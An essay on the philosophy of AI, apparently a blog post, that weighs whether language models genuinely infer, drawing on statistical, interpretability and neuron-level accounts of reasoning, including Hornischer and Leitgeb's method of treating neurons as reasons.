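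The line between association and inference may not be sharp. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems*, a post on a blog about the philosophy of neuroscience, proposes a continuum from merely causal transitions to conscious inferences in language. Buckner's theory fits this continuum better than Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's.

### Inference in the statistician's sense

Some researchers would accept a different meaning of "inference". In statistics, it means drawing a general conclusion from a sample, and in machine learning it means producing a prediction. Højer (2025) argues in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* that language models do this and that calling it reasoning is misleading. He describes a model as a Markov kernel, a function that takes the text so far and gives each possible next token a probability.

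On this description, modus ponens is an approximate regularity, and δ and ε measure how closely a model follows it. The model gives the right conclusion a probability of at least 1 − δ whenever the premises are in the text, and its probabilities change by no more than a small amount ε when someone rewords the premises without affecting the logic. Suppose the model gives "it conducts" a probability of 0.97 after one wording and 0.90 after another. Then δ must be at least 0.10 to cover both, and ε at least 0.07. A perfect reasoner would have zero for both. Højer points out that training does not force either number to zero, because it rewards matching the text rather than obeying logic.

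Højer is right that this objective doesn't guarantee consistency. But any device that turns text into probabilities can be described as a Markov kernel, including a program that stores modus ponens as an explicit rule and always gives the valid conclusion a probability of 1. We can therefore use the description to measure how well a system fits the rule, but not to determine whether the rule guides it.

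In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) make a similar case about abduction, which is reasoning from an effect to a likely cause. For example, someone who sees a wet lawn may suppose that it has rained. A language model can offer the same explanation, but they argue that it does so because people's explanations have left patterns in its training text. They add that the process contains no explicit logical rules and that the model doesn't check its explanation against the world.

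A system without explicit rules may still have tacit ones, and most people learn to explain things from other people's explanations. The point about checking is stronger, because a person who suspects a sprinkler can go and look for one. Floridi and colleagues accept that other systems can supply this step, as when a model runs a search and revises its answer. The model and search tool together then do something that the model alone does not.

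### Beliefs and reasons as descriptions of a network

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers proposed that researchers should describe AI systems by their propositional attitudes, such as believing that a wire is copper or wanting it to conduct. He wants to keep a running log of these attitudes. A list of active concepts, such as "copper" and "conducts", would not distinguish a system that believes the wire conducts from one that only considers whether it does. To identify an inference, researchers need to know which propositions the system accepts as premises. Hornischer and Leitgeb write in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* that, according to Chalmers, there is not yet a broad and reliable technique for finding them.

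Hornischer and Leitgeb offer a first step, which treats each neuron as a reason for or against propositions. They run the network on a set of examples, such as images of handwritten digits, and record the neuron's activation for each one. The list of activations is the neuron's reasons vector. They then start with a probability for each image, multiply it by e raised to the neuron's activation for that image, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The strength of the reason for a proposition is

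α = ½ log(odds after ÷ odds before).

Suppose two of four equally likely images show a 3. If a neuron has an activation of 2 for those two and 0 for the others, the odds of a 3 rise from 1 to e², or about 7.4, and the neuron's strength, α, is 1. Hornischer and Leitgeb mention a neuron with a strength of 2.36 for the digit 3. If all ten digits are equally common, that strength raises the probability of a 3 from 10 per cent to about 93 per cent.

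They tested the method on LeNet, a network that classifies more than 99 per cent of images of digits correctly. For images of each digit, they shifted the activations of the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against that digit. For every digit except 1, this changed the network's answer in all cases. It was harder to make the network report a particular digit that wasn't there. Shifting the 20 neurons that counted most strongly for the digit worked about 60 per cent of the time, and less often for 3, 4 and 9.

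These results show that the groups of neurons affect the answer roughly as we would expect from the strengths. A single neuron's strength is less informative. In a network whose units replace negative numbers with zero, we could double a neuron's activations and halve its outgoing weights without changing any output, but the neuron's strength in the example with four images would double.

Hornischer and Leitgeb define having a reason for a proposition as an attitude of an agent, who then gives the proposition a higher probability, but their calculation does not require such an agent. The researcher chooses the images, the propositions and the starting probabilities, and could do the same for a thermometer's daily readings, where high readings would be strong evidence for "it is summer". The method can therefore describe what a neuron's activation is evidence for without showing that the network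 treats it as evidence.

Chalmers's proposal assumes more, since a belief normally belongs to a believer, but here the believer would be the system as a whole. The log is for researchers, and no part of the system has to read it. An inner agent would be needed only if something had to understand the beliefs for them to produce behaviour, and a mechanism like the one for modus ponens avoids that requirement.

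### Reasoning by the system and inference in its parts

A small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image on the eye. The visual system has to use other cues to tell them apart, and many psychologists call this inference. But the person just sees a house in the distance. Gottlieb and colleagues use vision to warn that a system can have an ability that involves inference without making the inference itself. A language model that plays chess or writes code may likewise contain parts that infer, but this would not show that the model itself does.

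One way to tell whether an inference belongs to the whole system or only to a circuit within it is to look at what the system can do with the conclusion. If a circuit in the network derives "the wire conducts", but the result only affects how the network ends its sentence, the inference belongs to the circuit. It more plausibly belongs to the whole system if the system can also use the conclusion to warn someone not to touch the wire, combine it with a new premise, and withdraw it on learning that the wire is plastic. Evans drew a similar contrast between a person who believes that something is poisonous and a rat that only avoids it.

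Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition falls short of this in one respect. The model used the last digit computed by one of its paths, but its false report of carrying a 1 suggests that it could not access that path's steps when explaining its answer. People are often no better at reporting quick inferences, which is a reason not to require accurate reports for something to count as reasoning.

Gottlieb and colleagues' argument about frozen weights also depends on what counts as the system. They mention that it could be a model such as GPT-5 or one of its many running copies, and they hope the choice doesn't matter. All the copies share the same weights, which do not change when a user tells one copy that the wire is plastic. The activations in that conversation do change, and the copy's answer to whether the wire conducts may change too. If anything draws a conclusion from what the user said, the running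 copy is a better candidate than the weights.
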